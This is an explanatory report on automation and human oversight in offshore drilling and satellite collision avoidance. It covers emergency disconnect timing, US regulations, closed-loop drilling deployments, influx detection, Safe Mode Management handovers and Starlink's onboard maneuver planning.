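In the last row, the formula gives a yellow time of minus 23 seconds, so no circle could provide a full 90 seconds of warning. The crew would have to treat the storm itself as the warning. The sample guidelines take a similar approach to even worse weather, in which a blackout means red immediately, wherever the rig is.

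The same sample rig needs about 90 seconds after a blackout to restart all its thrusters. With the 46-second sequence, power would return just before the red limit, and the crew might keep both the rig's position and its connection to the well. With the 75-second sequence, they would have to disconnect 23 seconds before the thrusters came back. A faster sequence therefore makes a late disconnection less likely and spares some crews an unnecessary one.

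Fleece describes a drillship that lost thruster power in November 2006 in about 1,840 meters of water. The trouble began at 6:56 in the morning. The ship crossed its 25-meter yellow circle at 6:58 and its 41-meter red circle at 6:59, when the crew started the disconnect sequence. They had roughly three minutes in all to respond. The ship stopped 444 meters from the well.

### Seconds in shallow water

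A short riser tilts more for each meter of drift, so a rig in shallow water has much less time to disconnect. For example, if damage would occur 40 seconds after the rig starts to drift and the disconnect sequence takes 30 seconds, someone must give the order within the first 10 seconds.

Imset and colleagues (2018), in *The Level of Automation in Emergency Quick Disconnect Decision Making*, worked out a drive-off scenario with dynamic positioning operators. They allotted 10 seconds to detecting the rig's loss of position and 5 seconds to diagnosing a drive-off. In the shallow-water example, the operator would notice the problem at the deadline and diagnose it 5 seconds too late, and would still need time to decide and reach the button. Meeting the 90-second industry standard would not prevent the damage, because even a disconnect sequence half that long could not finish in time.

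Equipment makers have started to shorten the disconnect sequence itself. In June 2026 the manufacturer NOV and the drilling company Odfjell tested a faster system on a rig. According to company figures in Ocean News' *NOV & Odfjell Cut Emergency Disconnect Time to Under Six Seconds* (2026), the whole sequence took under 6 seconds, against an original goal of 10 to 12. The shear rams closed in less than 3 seconds, down from about 22, and the riser connector also released in under 3. The system is faster because emergency pressure bottles send more hydraulic fluid to the rams, as NOV's brochure *Rapid EDS* (2026) explains. In the brochure, NOV promises disconnection in as little as 8 seconds, compared with 25 seconds to more than a minute for standard sequences.

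The faster rams alone would save about 19 seconds. In the example, the sequence would shrink from 30 seconds to 11 and the deadline would move from 10 seconds to 29. An operator who took the allotted 15 seconds to detect and diagnose the problem would have 14 left to decide and act.

The gain in distance is larger still, because a rig pushed from rest by a constant force moves a distance that grows with the square of the time. If the point of disconnect is 16 meters away and the rig reaches it in 40 seconds, a 10-second deadline puts the red circle at 16 × (10/40)² = 1 meter, while a 29-second deadline puts it at 8.4 meters. The Marine Technology Society's sample rig can move 3 meters before the first warning. With a red circle of 1 meter, ordinary waves would keep setting off a disconnection, so the well would be practically undrillable with the slower equipment in those conditions.

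It is less clear that real operators can meet a 29-second deadline. The best timings come from shuttle tankers, which hold position near a floating production vessel while loading oil. *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?* (Fiander, 2024) reports five actual drive-offs from a paper by Jan Erik Vinnem and Jayantha Liyanage. The operators who acted after 30 and about 40 seconds avoided a collision, while those who took 50, 80 and 100 seconds collided. All five took longer than 29 seconds. In simulated drive-offs, the first alarms came 9 to 12 seconds after the fault, which fits the 10 seconds that Imset and colleagues allowed for detection, so the extra time went mostly to diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. Five cases are very few, and a tanker operator has to choose between stopping, turning and steering past the other vessel, whereas a driller has one button to press. Still,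 the 15-second allowance looks optimistic. Town and colleagues warn that operators tend to underestimate the time they need, especially if they have trained for an emergency but never experienced one.

### Who may start what under American rules

US regulations assign some of these actions to machines and others to people. The federal rule on subsea blowout preventer (BOP) systems, 30 CFR 250.734, requires three emergency systems on a dynamically positioned rig.

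- The autoshear closes the well automatically if the lower marine riser package comes off.
- The deadman closes the well automatically if both control units on the seabed lose hydraulic supply and signals at the same time.
- The emergency disconnect sequence closes the well and releases the riser, and the regulation defines it as "designed to be manually activated".

Rigs held by anchors need only the autoshear and the deadman.

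The automatic systems act only after the connection to the rig has failed. On the Deepwater Horizon, a valve between the two halves of the stack triggered the autoshear when the halves separated. The deadman required three simultaneous losses: electrical power and communication from the surface, communication with the other control unit, and hydraulic pressure. It then closed the blind shear ram using batteries and pressure bottles on the seabed. Nobody on the rig could have given a useful order by then, so the automatic response took no decision away from a person. Closing the well is also nearly always right at that stage. However, neither system releases the riser, and a rig that drifts too far with its riser attached may tear the equipment apart before either system operates.

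The one action that could prevent the damage therefore depends on a person. To guard against unplanned disconnections, the regulation also requires companies to have preventive procedures and control panels that need two hands for critical functions. These precautions probably add a second or so in a real emergency, which is trivial in deep water but matters more in the shallow-water example.

This section of the offshore regulations changed in the summer of 2026. BSEE issued a rule on 10 June that incorporated 23 new and 40 updated industry standards into the regulations, effective 10 August, according to Govly's *BSEE Final Rule* (2026). They include the 2018 edition of API Standard 53, as the American standards institute NIST records in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026). The rule's purpose was to update technical standards, and the text in force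 on 13 August still defines the disconnect sequence as manually activated. The section does not expressly forbid adding an automatic trigger.

The section also limits how fast a sequence can be, because the sequence must close at least two shear rams one after the other, with enough delay between them to give the best seal. NOV's published figures, under 3 seconds for shearing and under 3 for the connector, leave little time for that delay, so a rig subject to the American rule might not achieve the six-second total.

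### Rigs that disconnect by themselves

Some rigs on the Norwegian continental shelf start the disconnect sequence automatically when they cross the red line. Kjørstad (2018), in *A Systems Engineering Assessment of the Emergency Disconnect System*, interviewed people who had worked with automatic and manual systems. One explained that if the limit is 20 meters, an automatic system starts at 20.1 and nobody can stop it. A manual system lets the crew go slightly past the limit, which takes knowledge of the rig and "nerves of steel". Imset and colleagues appear to have used the same interviews with four operational staff, only one of them from an automatic rig, so the two works are not independent evidence.

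On an automatic rig, people authorize the disconnection entirely in advance. Engineers calculate the limit for a particular well, the owner and the client agree to it, and the machine applies it. A manual rig is similar, because the driller has the same written limit and is instructed to start the sequence there. In the Marine Technology Society's sample, red means "initiate EDS", with no further consultation. People have already made most of the decision on both kinds of rig, but the driller on a manual rig can still depart from the rule, for a good reason or a bad one.

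There are good reasons not to base the decision to disconnect on distance alone. Imset and colleagues list 45 pieces of information that can affect the decision, and the position measurement is only one of them. Operators listen to the thrusters and generators. They need to know whether the blowout preventer contains something the rams cannot cut, whether there is oil or gas on deck, and whether anyone is standing near equipment that will jump when the riser disconnects. A rule based on distance leaves out these other factors unless somebody builds them in.

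One of Kjørstad's cases is the reverse of the false navigation jump in the first section, because the automatic system failed to act when the rig really moved. A sudden wave pushed the rig from a good position straight out of its red circle. The movement was too fast for the positioning system to follow, and it disabled the automatic disconnect function. The operator looked at the raw satellite-navigation data and pressed the button. The case shows that an automatic rig still needs someone ready to act by hand.

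Operators can also automate part of the detection that comes before a disconnect, while a person still decides whether to disconnect. The equipment maker Kongsberg offers an alert system that raises the rig's status when a measurement passes its limit. The operator can also raise the status, but has only limited power to lower it in automatic mode.

### A false disconnection against a late one

A disconnection is expensive even when it goes perfectly. The crew loses the pipe it has cut and must later recover the well, and fluid from the open riser can escape into the sea. Imset and colleagues found that operators' awareness of these consequences may delay their decision to disconnect or lead them to exceed the limits they agreed to beforehand.

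A calculation helps show when that reluctance makes sense. Let C be the cost of disconnecting, L the cost of the damage if the rig passes the point of disconnect while still attached, and p the chance that this will happen if the crew stays connected. Disconnecting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or p is greater than C/L. If the damage would cost 50 times as much as disconnecting, the crew should disconnect as soon as the chance of damage exceeds 2%. That decision would be correct even though most such disconnections would turn out to have been unnecessary.

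Before the red line, waiting is useful because the thrusters may restart. Waiting any longer at the red line has almost no value because the disconnect sequence could no longer finish in time. The crew on a manual rig must therefore hold off at yellow and act immediately at red, while worrying about costs already factored into the written limit. Automatic disconnection removes the hesitation at red. One of Kjørstad's interviewees added that it also lets the crew say afterward that the system started the sequence according to preset limits. A company could give a manual crew much of the same reassurance by promising never to penalize a disconnection at the red line.

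A limit on something other than distance, such as engine load, can bring the decision forward. In March 2006, a floating rig in about 2,090 meters of water needed more and more engine power to hold its position against a growing current. Its owner's policy was to declare red when the load passed 80% of available power. After a fuel leak put one engine out of service, the manager on board ordered the disconnection, with the load above 85%. As the rig came free, or shortly after, the remaining engines failed and it drifted almost 600 meters. Fleece presents the case as one of good preparation. If the crew had waited for a distance limit, they would have been disconnecting during a blackout.

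Few operators have had to make this choice. Thigpen, Boyer and Stewart (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis (PRA) of a Mobile Offshore Drilling Unit (MODU)*, estimated for NASA and an oil company that a typical modern rig in the Gulf of Mexico would make fewer than five emergency disconnections per 100 wells. Drift-offs accounted for over 90% of the risk. The largest single contributor in normal operations was human error well before the emergency, in failing to prepare the vessel and point it the right way ahead of extreme weather. The estimated rate comes from a model that uses generic equipment data and excludes full blackouts, except those caused by a false emergency shutdown, so the true rate may well be higher. Of the four operational staff Kjørstad interviewed, two had been through one disconnection each and the other two had been through none.

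### When the equipment does not obey

In most published accounts of American disconnections, crews gave the order in time. The problems came from whatever caused the emergency or from equipment that could not carry out the order. These accounts are poor evidence that people are fast enough in general, because they favor deep water, where crews have minutes to respond, and a near miss on a shallow well may never be made public.

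*Blackout Condition Results in Loss of Station Keeping Ability*, a 2022 alert from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, describes an emergency on a drillship. The ship's fire detection system received a false message that the water-mist system had released water onto all six engines. As designed, the detection system shut down the three running engines and blocked all six from starting, which also prevented the automatic restart after a blackout. The ship drifted to its red circle, where the driller pressed the button to start the disconnect sequence and secured the well. The designers' analysis of possible failures had missed that one controller could stop every engine, which carrying spare engines in separate rooms is meant to prevent.

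BSEE's *Blackout and Weather-Driven EDS Incidents Underscore the Need for Stronger Operational Discipline* (2025) describes two more recent cases on a dynamically positioned drillship. In the first, a seaman doing monthly maintenance used the wrong control panel, about 3 meters from the right one, and shut the valves that supply the diesel generators. Neither panel had a clear label or a guard. In the second, a waterspout hit the ship with winds of about 60 knots, which the latest forecast had not predicted. The crew moved from yellow to red and disconnected once they realized the ship could not hold its position. Both disconnections caused pollution. The first was entirely avoidable, though not through a faster disconnect sequence or a quicker operator.

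In April 2012, someone on a drillship pressed a button marked "auto surge", which switched the ship's forward and backward movement from automatic to joystick control. The ship began to drift at 8:47, and the operator noticed a minute later. Researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF (2019) call such events mode surprises and list them among the common difficulties of this job. When the ship was 40 meters off the well, the driller was ordered to disconnect. The blowout preventer did not respond, because the crew had been testing the deadman. For the test they had cut electrical power and drained hydraulic pressure from the stack, so it could not respond to any command from the surface.

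In about 1,080 meters of water, the ship drifted 59 meters off position before the crew brought it back. Fleece calculates that the riser's lower joint bent less than four degrees. A successful disconnection may therefore have been unnecessary, though nobody could have known that when the ship was at 40 meters. The owner put a cover over the button. Newer control systems let crews test the automatic deadman sequence by simulating the loss of power and pressure, so the manual sequence can stay available during the test.

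The Deepwater Horizon crew faced the same problem in a far worse form on 20 April 2010, when oil and gas came up the well and exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. The rig had not drifted, but disconnecting was a way to escape from the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014) confirms that the deadman and autoshear systems were automatic, while a person had to start the disconnect sequence. The order to disconnect traveled from a panel on the rig through surface electronics and down a cable to the seabed, and an explosion could cut that path at several points.

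Investigators have disagreed about what happened next. A forensic report by the engineering firm DNV concluded that the sequence never began, probably because the first explosion had cut communication with the stack. Bud's Offshore Energy's *More on the Deepwater Horizon BOP Failure* (2011) disputes this, citing an account of lights flashing on the panel, as they would if the sequence had started. On that view, the sequence may have started but stopped when the ram could not close fully. Flashing lights show only that the panel registered an order, not whether the order reached the seabed.

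According to the trade magazine Drilling Contractor, the Chemical Safety Board later concluded that the blind shear ram probably did close that night, days earlier than other investigations had found. If so, the most likely trigger was the deadman, since the fire and explosions would have caused the losses that activate it. The ram still failed to seal the well. In *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed*, the board explains that the drill pipe had probably buckled in the first minutes of the blowout, while the crew was trying to regain control, and that the bent pipe kept the ram from making a clean cut. By this account, neither a faster order nor an automatic one would have been enough to seal the well once the pipe had buckled. Since May 2023, American rules have required a subsea blowout preventer to be able to move the whole pipe into the path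 of the blades before it cuts.

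## Automated drilling and handing control back to the driller

A crew disconnects from a well only as a last resort. They first try to keep the well under control, and software does a growing share of this work. Unlike a rig drifting off its well, a drilling operation can often pause, and designers can use that pause to return control to someone who has not been following events closely.

### What the software measures and adjusts

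The driller controls three main machines from a cabin beside the drill floor. The draw-works is a winch that raises and lowers the drill string, the top drive turns the string, and the mud pumps push drilling fluid, or "mud", down through it. The mud leaves through the bit and returns up the annulus, the space around the string, carrying rock cuttings. The mud's pressure also holds back the oil, gas and water in the rock. If the pressure falls too low, those fluids flow into the well, and if it rises too high, the rock cracks and the mud flows into the cracks.

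In closed-loop drilling, software reads the sensors, compares the readings with a model of the well, changes the machine settings itself and reads the result. Most measurements come from the surface: the weight on the winch, the torque, the pump strokes and the pressure in the pipe that feeds the string. Readings from near the bit usually travel up as pressure pulses in the mud, which transmit data slowly, so the software has to estimate most of what is happening below.

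The time available to respond varies widely between events. Torque can build within seconds when the drill string catches on something, and a pump that starts too fast can crack the rock about as quickly. Cuttings can clog the annulus within minutes. A kick, which is an influx of gas or fluid, usually develops over minutes, but gas expands as it rises, so the flow speeds up. Mud losses can start suddenly at a new crack or begin as a slow seep. Any of these events can cause the pipe to get stuck, as can leaving it still for too long.

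Other problems develop over hours. *Drilling automation can now integrate predictive intelligence for faster decision making* (Welmer, 2026) describes a Norwegian well in which a pressure reading rose slowly for several hours, which suggested that cuttings were collecting. The crew discussed it, tested faster rotation in a simulation and then used it in the well, and the pressure fell. They had time to approve that decision, but nobody could approve every response to a torque spike.

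### Following rules and choosing actions

Welmer is the chief technology officer of Sekal, a Norwegian supplier of drilling software. He distinguishes static automation, which repeats planned steps whatever the state of the well, from adaptive control, which keeps recalculating the safe limits from physical models. Although the limits move, adaptive control can still follow fixed rules, because engineers have decided beforehand what happens when a reading crosses a limit.

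In *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues give typical responses of this kind from their work at the Norwegian research institute NORCE.

| Warning sign | First response | Attempted recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the winch outside its limits | Move the string the other way | Move it up and down while pumping and rotating |
| Torque too high | Stop rotating, unwind the string, lift the bit | Move the string without rotation, then restart rotation in steps |
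| Pump pressure too high | Cut the pump rate, lift the bit | Find a rate the well can take, or stop the pumps, then work the string to break up the debris |

Above these rules they placed a program that chooses what to do next. It can drill on at full or reduced speed, move the string up and down to clear cuttings, or pause to measure friction. For each sequence of actions it estimates

expected time = time to carry out the actions + Σ (probability of each incident × time to fix it)

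and it picks the sequence with the lowest total. Suppose a fast plan takes 10 hours with a 10% chance of a stuck pipe that costs 40 hours, while a cautious plan takes 11 hours with a 3% chance. The expected times are 14 hours and 12.2 hours, so the program drills cautiously.

The program never has an exact value for the friction in the well, so it works with a range of likely values. In one test, Cayeux and colleagues gave it the same average friction twice but made the estimate less certain the second time. With the less certain estimate, it recommended stopping for a friction test, although the test does not deepen the well. The probabilities came from simulations, which took five days of computing and produced ten drilled sections and about 100 examples of each type of action. The program used these statistics to work out its policy in advance and did not learn by trial and error on a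 real well.

This is a sensible way to balance speed against caution, but it counts every incident as lost time. That measure does not account for the deaths a blowout can cause, so the calculation is acceptable only within limits that the program cannot relax to go faster. Cayeux and colleagues built such limits into the layers below this calculation. Their work does not cover influxes or managed pressure drilling, a technique for controlling well pressure more closely.

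People control such a program mostly by setting its costs and limits. A speaker on an August 2026 panel reported by Drilling Contractor said staff now discuss whether the software should be aggressive or conservative. This choice is a form of advance authorization, and it works only if the people making it understand what a more aggressive setting will do when drilling goes badly.

### Deployments in Norway, Guyana and the Gulf

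Halliburton and Sekal supplied Equinor's system in Norway and announced it in February 2025. According to Hart Energy (2025), it steered the bit, managed the flow and pressure in the well and controlled the rig's machines while the bit was cutting rock. Halliburton said that Equinor could place a well precisely with a single push of a button. The driller set limits that the software had to stay within, and a remote team watched the operation. Welmer describes that team as being "in the loop", but "on the loop" would be more accurate if the software did not wait for their approval.

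ExxonMobil and Halliburton went further off Guyana, in a project they announced in March 2026. Offshore (2026) reports that the system interpreted measurements of the surrounding rock, steered the well within the reservoir and adjusted the rig to match. It replaced the usual step in which geologists interpret such data and pass instructions to the driller. The driller did not have to touch the controls in the reservoir section and was in effect a supervisor. The companies reported faster drilling and better contact with the reservoir. The lack of interventions is good evidence that the software could handle that section, but it doesn't show how well a driller would have taken over.

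BP used automated managed pressure drilling at its Atlantis field in the Gulf of Mexico in October 2025, in about 2,100 meters of water. In this technique, a seal closes the top of the annulus and the returning mud passes through an adjustable valve called the choke. Tightening the choke raises the pressure in the well much faster than pumping in heavier mud does. In JPT's *BP Optimizes ‘On the Go’ Using Automated Drilling Through MPD* (2026), BP's head of wells, Ann Davies, says the system used data from down the well to optimize drilling as it went and worked reliably on its first run. She describes full closed-loop automation as the eventual goal, so people evidently still controlled part of the process.

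SLB and Equinor drilled 99% of a 2.6-kilometer section off Brazil in autonomous mode. Energy Connects' *SLB and Equinor drill most autonomous well in Brazil* reports a 60% gain in drilling speed as the result of a five-well program, though some coverage attributes the gain to that section. The percentage of distance drilled autonomously is a poor measure of safety, since the remaining 1% may contain all the difficult moments.

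An earlier Norwegian system has a much longer record, with about ten years of use on more than 1,000 North Sea wells, according to the research center DigiWells (2025). Technical sidetracks, in which a crew drills a new hole around a problem, occurred in 9% of those wells instead of 30%. Better planning and equipment over the same decade may explain part of that drop. The figures are also not evidence for the automated system drillers now use, which DigiWells describes as a further development with fault detection and safe operating limits.

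Systems that choose their own actions have mostly run on test rigs. NORCE drilled a 500-meter well without human intervention at Ullrigg, its full-scale test center. In another test, described in the program of IADC's *The One Rig Approach* (2026), separate advisory programs with no prior information about one another worked together and replanned the drilling while it was under way.

### Detecting an influx and closing the well

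An influx is the event that most needs a fast response, and detecting one starts with comparing how much mud the pumps send into the well with how much comes out. When the well is steady, the two amounts are equal. If more comes out, something else may be entering the well.

1. The software compares the flow out with the flow in and watches the volume in the mud tanks.
2. It corrects for harmless causes. Waves move a floating rig and change the volume in the riser, mud expands as it warms, and some rock takes in mud while the pumps run and gives it back when they stop.
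3. If the difference persists, the software raises an alarm.
4. The driller lifts the bit, stops the rotation and the pumps, and checks whether the well is still flowing. The string has to stop at a height where the blowout preventer will close on plain pipe and not on a thick joint.
5. The driller closes the preventer around the pipe, and the crew reads the pressures to work out what has entered the well.

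An automatic shut-in carries out the last two steps without waiting for approval. In managed pressure drilling, the software can first tighten the choke, which may stop a small influx without closing the preventer. In deep water, timing also matters because closing the well cannot contain gas that has already risen past the preventer into the riser.

The volume that enters is roughly

influx volume = rate × (detection time + confirmation time + closing time)

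Suppose fluid flows into a well at 300 liters a minute, and it takes four minutes to detect the influx, three to confirm it and one to close the well. By then, 2,400 liters have entered. Detecting the influx in one minute reduces that by 900 liters, and confirming it automatically in half a minute reduces it by another 750, so only 750 liters enter. The real reduction would be larger, because light gas in the well lowers the pressure and speeds up the flow.

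Faster detection helps little if crews stop trusting the alarms. Davies puts the accuracy of BP's early detection algorithms at about 90%, even without managed pressure drilling. She adds that training them for managed pressure drilling took longer because of the number of variables, so these algorithms use machine learning. The 90% figure doesn't separate missed influxes from false alarms or show how much fluid enters the well before the alarm.

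Suppose a program judges the well once an hour, one hour in 1,000 contains an influx, and the program is right 90% of the time whether or not there is an influx. Over 10,000 hours it would catch nine of ten influxes and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. BP's software presumably does much better, since no crew would tolerate so many false alarms, but the example shows why a good accuracy figure alone does not justify an automatic shut-in. Each false shut-in stops the drill string and the mud circulation, which can leave the pipe stuck.

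The evidence from accident records is indirect. A statistical analysis of Texas land wells in BSEE's *Evaluation of Automated Well Safety and Early Kick Detection Technologies* (2015) found that managed pressure drilling reduced the frequency of losses of well control. This supports the technique as a whole but doesn't isolate the value of automatic detection, and land wells don't have the risers or waves involved in offshore drilling. On the narrower problem of stalled drilling motors, the drilling contractor Helmerich & Payne claims in *Recovery Control Closing the Loop in Automated Control Systems* that its software detected stalls faster than the driller in nearly all cases.

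### The NORCE scenarios and Safe Mode Management

Rodica Mihai and colleagues at NORCE address the driller's side of the problem in *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems*, a paper on systems that use AI. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, published an account of the paper with comments by Mihai. She uses "autonomous" for systems that make their own decisions in complex situations instead of only following predefined rules.

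The paper presents three "what if" scenarios. In the first, an autonomous system makes real-time drilling decisions from uncertain data, and the drillers have too little insight into it to intervene in time. In the second, AI runs a managed pressure operation under an operator's supervision, and the operator loses track of the situation because they can't see clearly enough what the system bases its decisions on. In the third, a planning tool built on a language model produces a plan with errors, and people use the plan because they don't understand the model's limitations.

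These examples are illustrations rather than experiments, and they call for different kinds of oversight. A plan exists before anyone drills, so a competent engineer can review it and reject it. The difficulty is knowing enough to judge it. In the two live operations, the pressure may leave its safe range before anyone can finish reading a five-minute explanation.

Mihai and colleagues match information to the user's role. Operators need to see what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while people in more supervisory roles need to understand its limitations. A driller might need to know that the software is treating a flow reading as unreliable and has slowed the pumps. A supervisor would need to know, ideally before the shift begins, that the software itself is unreliable whenever that reading is missing. Designers also have to decide what to leave out, because too much information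 makes it harder to find what matters. Mihai adds that systems from different suppliers may assess the same situation differently, and asks how software could detect and flag this.

Her main remedy for problems at handover is Safe Mode Management. The system moves the operation into a temporary safe state instead of shutting down abruptly or handing everything to the driller at once. The driller takes over after having had time to understand the situation. The method dates from *A Technical Approach to Safe Mode Management* (Cayeux, Mihai and colleagues, 2021), written by NORCE researchers with colleagues from the equipment maker NOV and from Sekal.

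In the system Cayeux and colleagues describe, one module continuously tracks the state of the process and what the rig is doing. If communication or equipment fails, or an attempted recovery does not work, a second module selects actions that suit the context, to reach a condition that should not immediately make things worse. Cayeux and colleagues assume that the driller may have very little awareness of the situation at that point, which is more realistic than Boeing's expectation that its pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

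### How long a well can wait

Safe Mode Management gives the driller a holding time, instead of the time to harm, in which to notice the handover, diagnose the problem and act. If drivers can need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task, a driller who has to work out the condition of a well probably needs minutes. The approach therefore depends on whether a well can be left alone for that long.

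If a remote program loses its connection while the well is steady, the rig can often wait for the driller by lifting the bit, keeping the mud moving and slowly turning the string. That may be tolerable for hours, although open rock can become unstable if left exposed too long. If the pumps have failed, there is less time, because cuttings settle around the pipe and the still mud thickens into a gel that takes extra pressure to break. If the annulus is clogged, continued pumping, which was safe in the first case, may crack the rock, so the software has to track the condition of the well and the equipment.

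In a presentation published by SINTEF (2014), drilling consultant John Thorogood explained that steady conditions are normal in aviation and process plants but rare in drilling. Even in a safe mode, therefore, drilling conditions usually keep changing, but more slowly.

After an influx, the safe state is a closed well, but it stays safe only for a limited time. Gas trapped in the well rises through the mud. If the gas cannot expand, it keeps its pressure as it rises, so the pressure throughout the well increases by about the pressure of the mud column it has climbed through. With mud of 1,500 kilograms per cubic meter, that is 0.147 bar per meter. Gas rising 300 meters an hour would add 44 bar an hour, and a well with 60 bar to spare before the rock cracks would reach that limit in about 80 minutes. Gas often rises more slowly or dissolves in oil-based mud, and a crew can bleed off some mud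 to relieve the pressure. Eighty minutes is plenty of time for a driller to catch up, but too little to leave the closed well unattended until morning.

Some wells have no safe state. If fluid is entering at one depth while mud escapes at another, raising the pressure worsens the loss and lowering it worsens the influx. The software can then only take the less harmful option, and people have to decide beforehand which one that is.

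A faulty sensor is a harder problem, because the software selects the safe state from what it measures. Suppose the meter for the returning mud sticks at its last value during an influx of gas. The well would look steady, so if an unrelated fault occurred, the software might circulate mud while waiting for the driller, which would carry the gas upward. Cayeux and colleagues acknowledge a milder problem, that the surface pressure reading can change because of a blockage inside the pipe that doesn't endanger the rock. Their friction estimates also stay constant between measurements while the real friction drifts.

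A better design would enter a safe mode when sensors disagree, choosing a state that is acceptable whichever sensor is right. When the flow meter reads normal but the tank gauge shows the mud tanks filling, closing the well wastes some time if the gauge is wrong and may prevent a blowout if it is right. The check must not rely on the suspect meter. DNV (2024) lists independent detection of unsafe conditions and a manual override among the barriers for AI in time-critical safety systems, and poor data quality among the threats. Runtime assurance similarly separates a simple monitor from the complex controller it overrides.

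Bad data is also fairly common. At the June 2026 forum whose program IADC published, Rob Blue of Juniper presented a system that runs 29 fixed-rule checks a day on data from American land wells. The system found active wells whose live data feeds were not connected. A daily check can catch a missing feed but not a meter that fails during an influx. William Fox of Corva, which makes cloud-based drilling software, covered timeouts between the cloud and the rig, and the need to show the driller which system is in control at any moment.

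### What happened on Norwegian rigs

Some automated systems hand over control without first entering a safe state. *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) drew on interviews with 27 people involved in two Norwegian drilling projects. Some interviewees described systems that switched themselves off when they reached their operating limits, leaving an operator who poorly understood the situation to decide what to do. Others said drillers turned off or ignored systems that would have worked, because the drillers did not understand the calculations behind them.

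Part of the confusion came from buying systems separately. The screens in the drilling cabin, the process control and the robots could each come from a different supplier and follow different logic, and new systems tended to bring new alarms. Some suppliers told the researchers that robots made training unnecessary, but crew members wanted simulator practice in situations near the limits of the system, where a takeover is most likely. One supplier had built a full-scale facility where operators could practice manual takeover with the same robots as on the rig. The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but the interviewees came from several companies and had different jobs.

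*Report of an audit of technology development* (2021), by Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil), describes similar weaknesses on the Transocean Enabler, a rig that was drilling for Equinor. The crew treated automatic mode as the default, and some said that the threshold for taking manual control was high. Transocean had largely failed to identify the risks of switching between modes, and most people on board were unaware of them. Transocean also could not show that it had analyzed whether drillers could notice and respond to alarms in time. The local procedures did not describe the early kick detection system.

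Working conditions made a good takeover even less likely. Drillers stayed in the chair for three to six hours at a time, and sometimes for a whole shift, although Bainbridge's sources expected vigilance to fail after half an hour. The auditors saw 28 detailed performance indicators that timed parts of the work in minutes and seconds, and Equinor also measured its contractor on efficient use of the automation. A driller who switches to manual because something feels wrong may therefore worsen the rig's figures. The rig had also received about 300 software changes since the installation, and Transocean could not clearly explain how it had handled the operational risk of some of them. Drillers' understanding of the system could therefore become outdated even if they paid attention.

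Four years later, in December 2025, the regulator audited the oil company Vår Energi and found serious breaches of the regulations, including in how the company qualified automated drilling technology (Havtil, 2026). On 5 February 2026 it ordered Vår Energi to set criteria for developing, testing and using the technology. The criteria had to reflect the actual conditions of use and be in place before the systems went into service.

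## Collision avoidance in satellite constellations

Satellites in low orbit, and almost anything that might hit them, travel at more than 7 kilometers per second. A satellite cannot pause while someone works out what is wrong, as a drilling crew often can. But tracking usually reveals a conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit, days before it happens, so operators have far more time to respond than a driller on a drifting rig. SpaceX still leaves the decision to move to software on board its Starlink internet satellites, mainly because there are so many conjunctions.

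As engineers from NASA and SpaceX describe it, the collision avoidance software follows fixed rules. It calculates the probability of a collision and changes the satellite's path if that probability exceeds a set limit. Their descriptions don't mention machine learning.

### From tracking data to a thruster firing

Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, describe the process that American operators normally use.

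1. Radars and telescopes track objects in orbit, and the US military's 19th Space Defense Squadron keeps a catalog of them.
2. A satellite operator sends the squadron a predicted trajectory that includes any planned maneuvers.
3. Every eight hours, the squadron screens these trajectories against the catalog, typically for the coming week. It looks for objects that enter an imaginary volume around each satellite.
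4. For each such object, the squadron sends the operator a conjunction data message with both predicted positions at closest approach and the uncertainty in each.
5. The operator calculates the probability of a collision and compares it with a maneuver threshold, the probability above which the satellite moves out of the way.
6. If the satellite has to move, the operator plans a maneuver, checks it for new conjunctions and commands the thrusters to fire.

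Newman and Hejduk tell operators of automated satellites to allow 16 hours between submitting a maneuver for screening and carrying it out, because a plan that just misses one screening has to wait for the next.

Starlink splits these steps between the ground and the satellite. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers from NASA and SpaceX, describes this division.

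| Step | Where | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Design the path the satellite should follow | Ground | In advance |
| Screen the predicted path against the catalog | Ground (US military) | Every 8 hours |
| Send the conjunction messages to the satellite | Ground | After screening |
| Update the satellite's position and look 48 hours ahead | On board | About every 10 minutes |
| Compare the path with the messages and replan if the risk is too high | On board | Same cycle |
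| Fire the thrusters | On board | Typically within 5 hours of the final plan |
| Send the new plan down | Satellite to ground | Next reasonable opportunity |

SpaceX asks for screening of a very large volume around each satellite, so the messages also cover objects that would come close only if the satellite changed course. The collision avoidance software can therefore check a possible maneuver against these objects without consulting the ground. Routine maneuvers are fixed 12 hours ahead, or 3 hours ahead for satellites that are climbing or descending. After that, only the collision avoidance software can change the plan.

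The satellite still depends on people and equipment on the ground for information about other objects. Newman and Hejduk argue that it matters little where the calculation runs if a satellite is in almost constant contact with its operators. It matters more whether the plan takes account of outside information and whether a person reviews each action. At SpaceX, people are on the loop. In a 2021 presentation quoted in Tesmanian's *SpaceX Discusses Starlink Orbital Space Safety Plan With The Federal Communications Commission*, the company said satellites plan avoidance maneuvers "without human input" while people keep an "oversight role". Staff can order a satellite to stay on its path during a conjunction. SpaceX also staffs a telephone line around the clock for other operators, and urgent emails page the people on duty.

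People also make some decisions weeks ahead. SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) describes how engineers design trajectories to keep satellites out of a region around each crewed station. The region extends 5 kilometers above and below the station, 40 kilometers to either side and 1,000 kilometers ahead and behind, and the planners add further margins. Automatic avoidance then has to handle only the approaches that this planning did not prevent.

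### How the software calculates the risk

The usual calculation of collision probability treats both objects as spheres and replaces them with a single combined sphere whose radius is the sum of theirs. It also assumes that the objects pass each other in a straight line, because the encounter is so brief, and that errors in their predicted positions follow a bell curve. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of methods for designing avoidance maneuvers, lists these assumptions and notes that the calculation becomes much simpler if the probability density is constant across the combined sphere.

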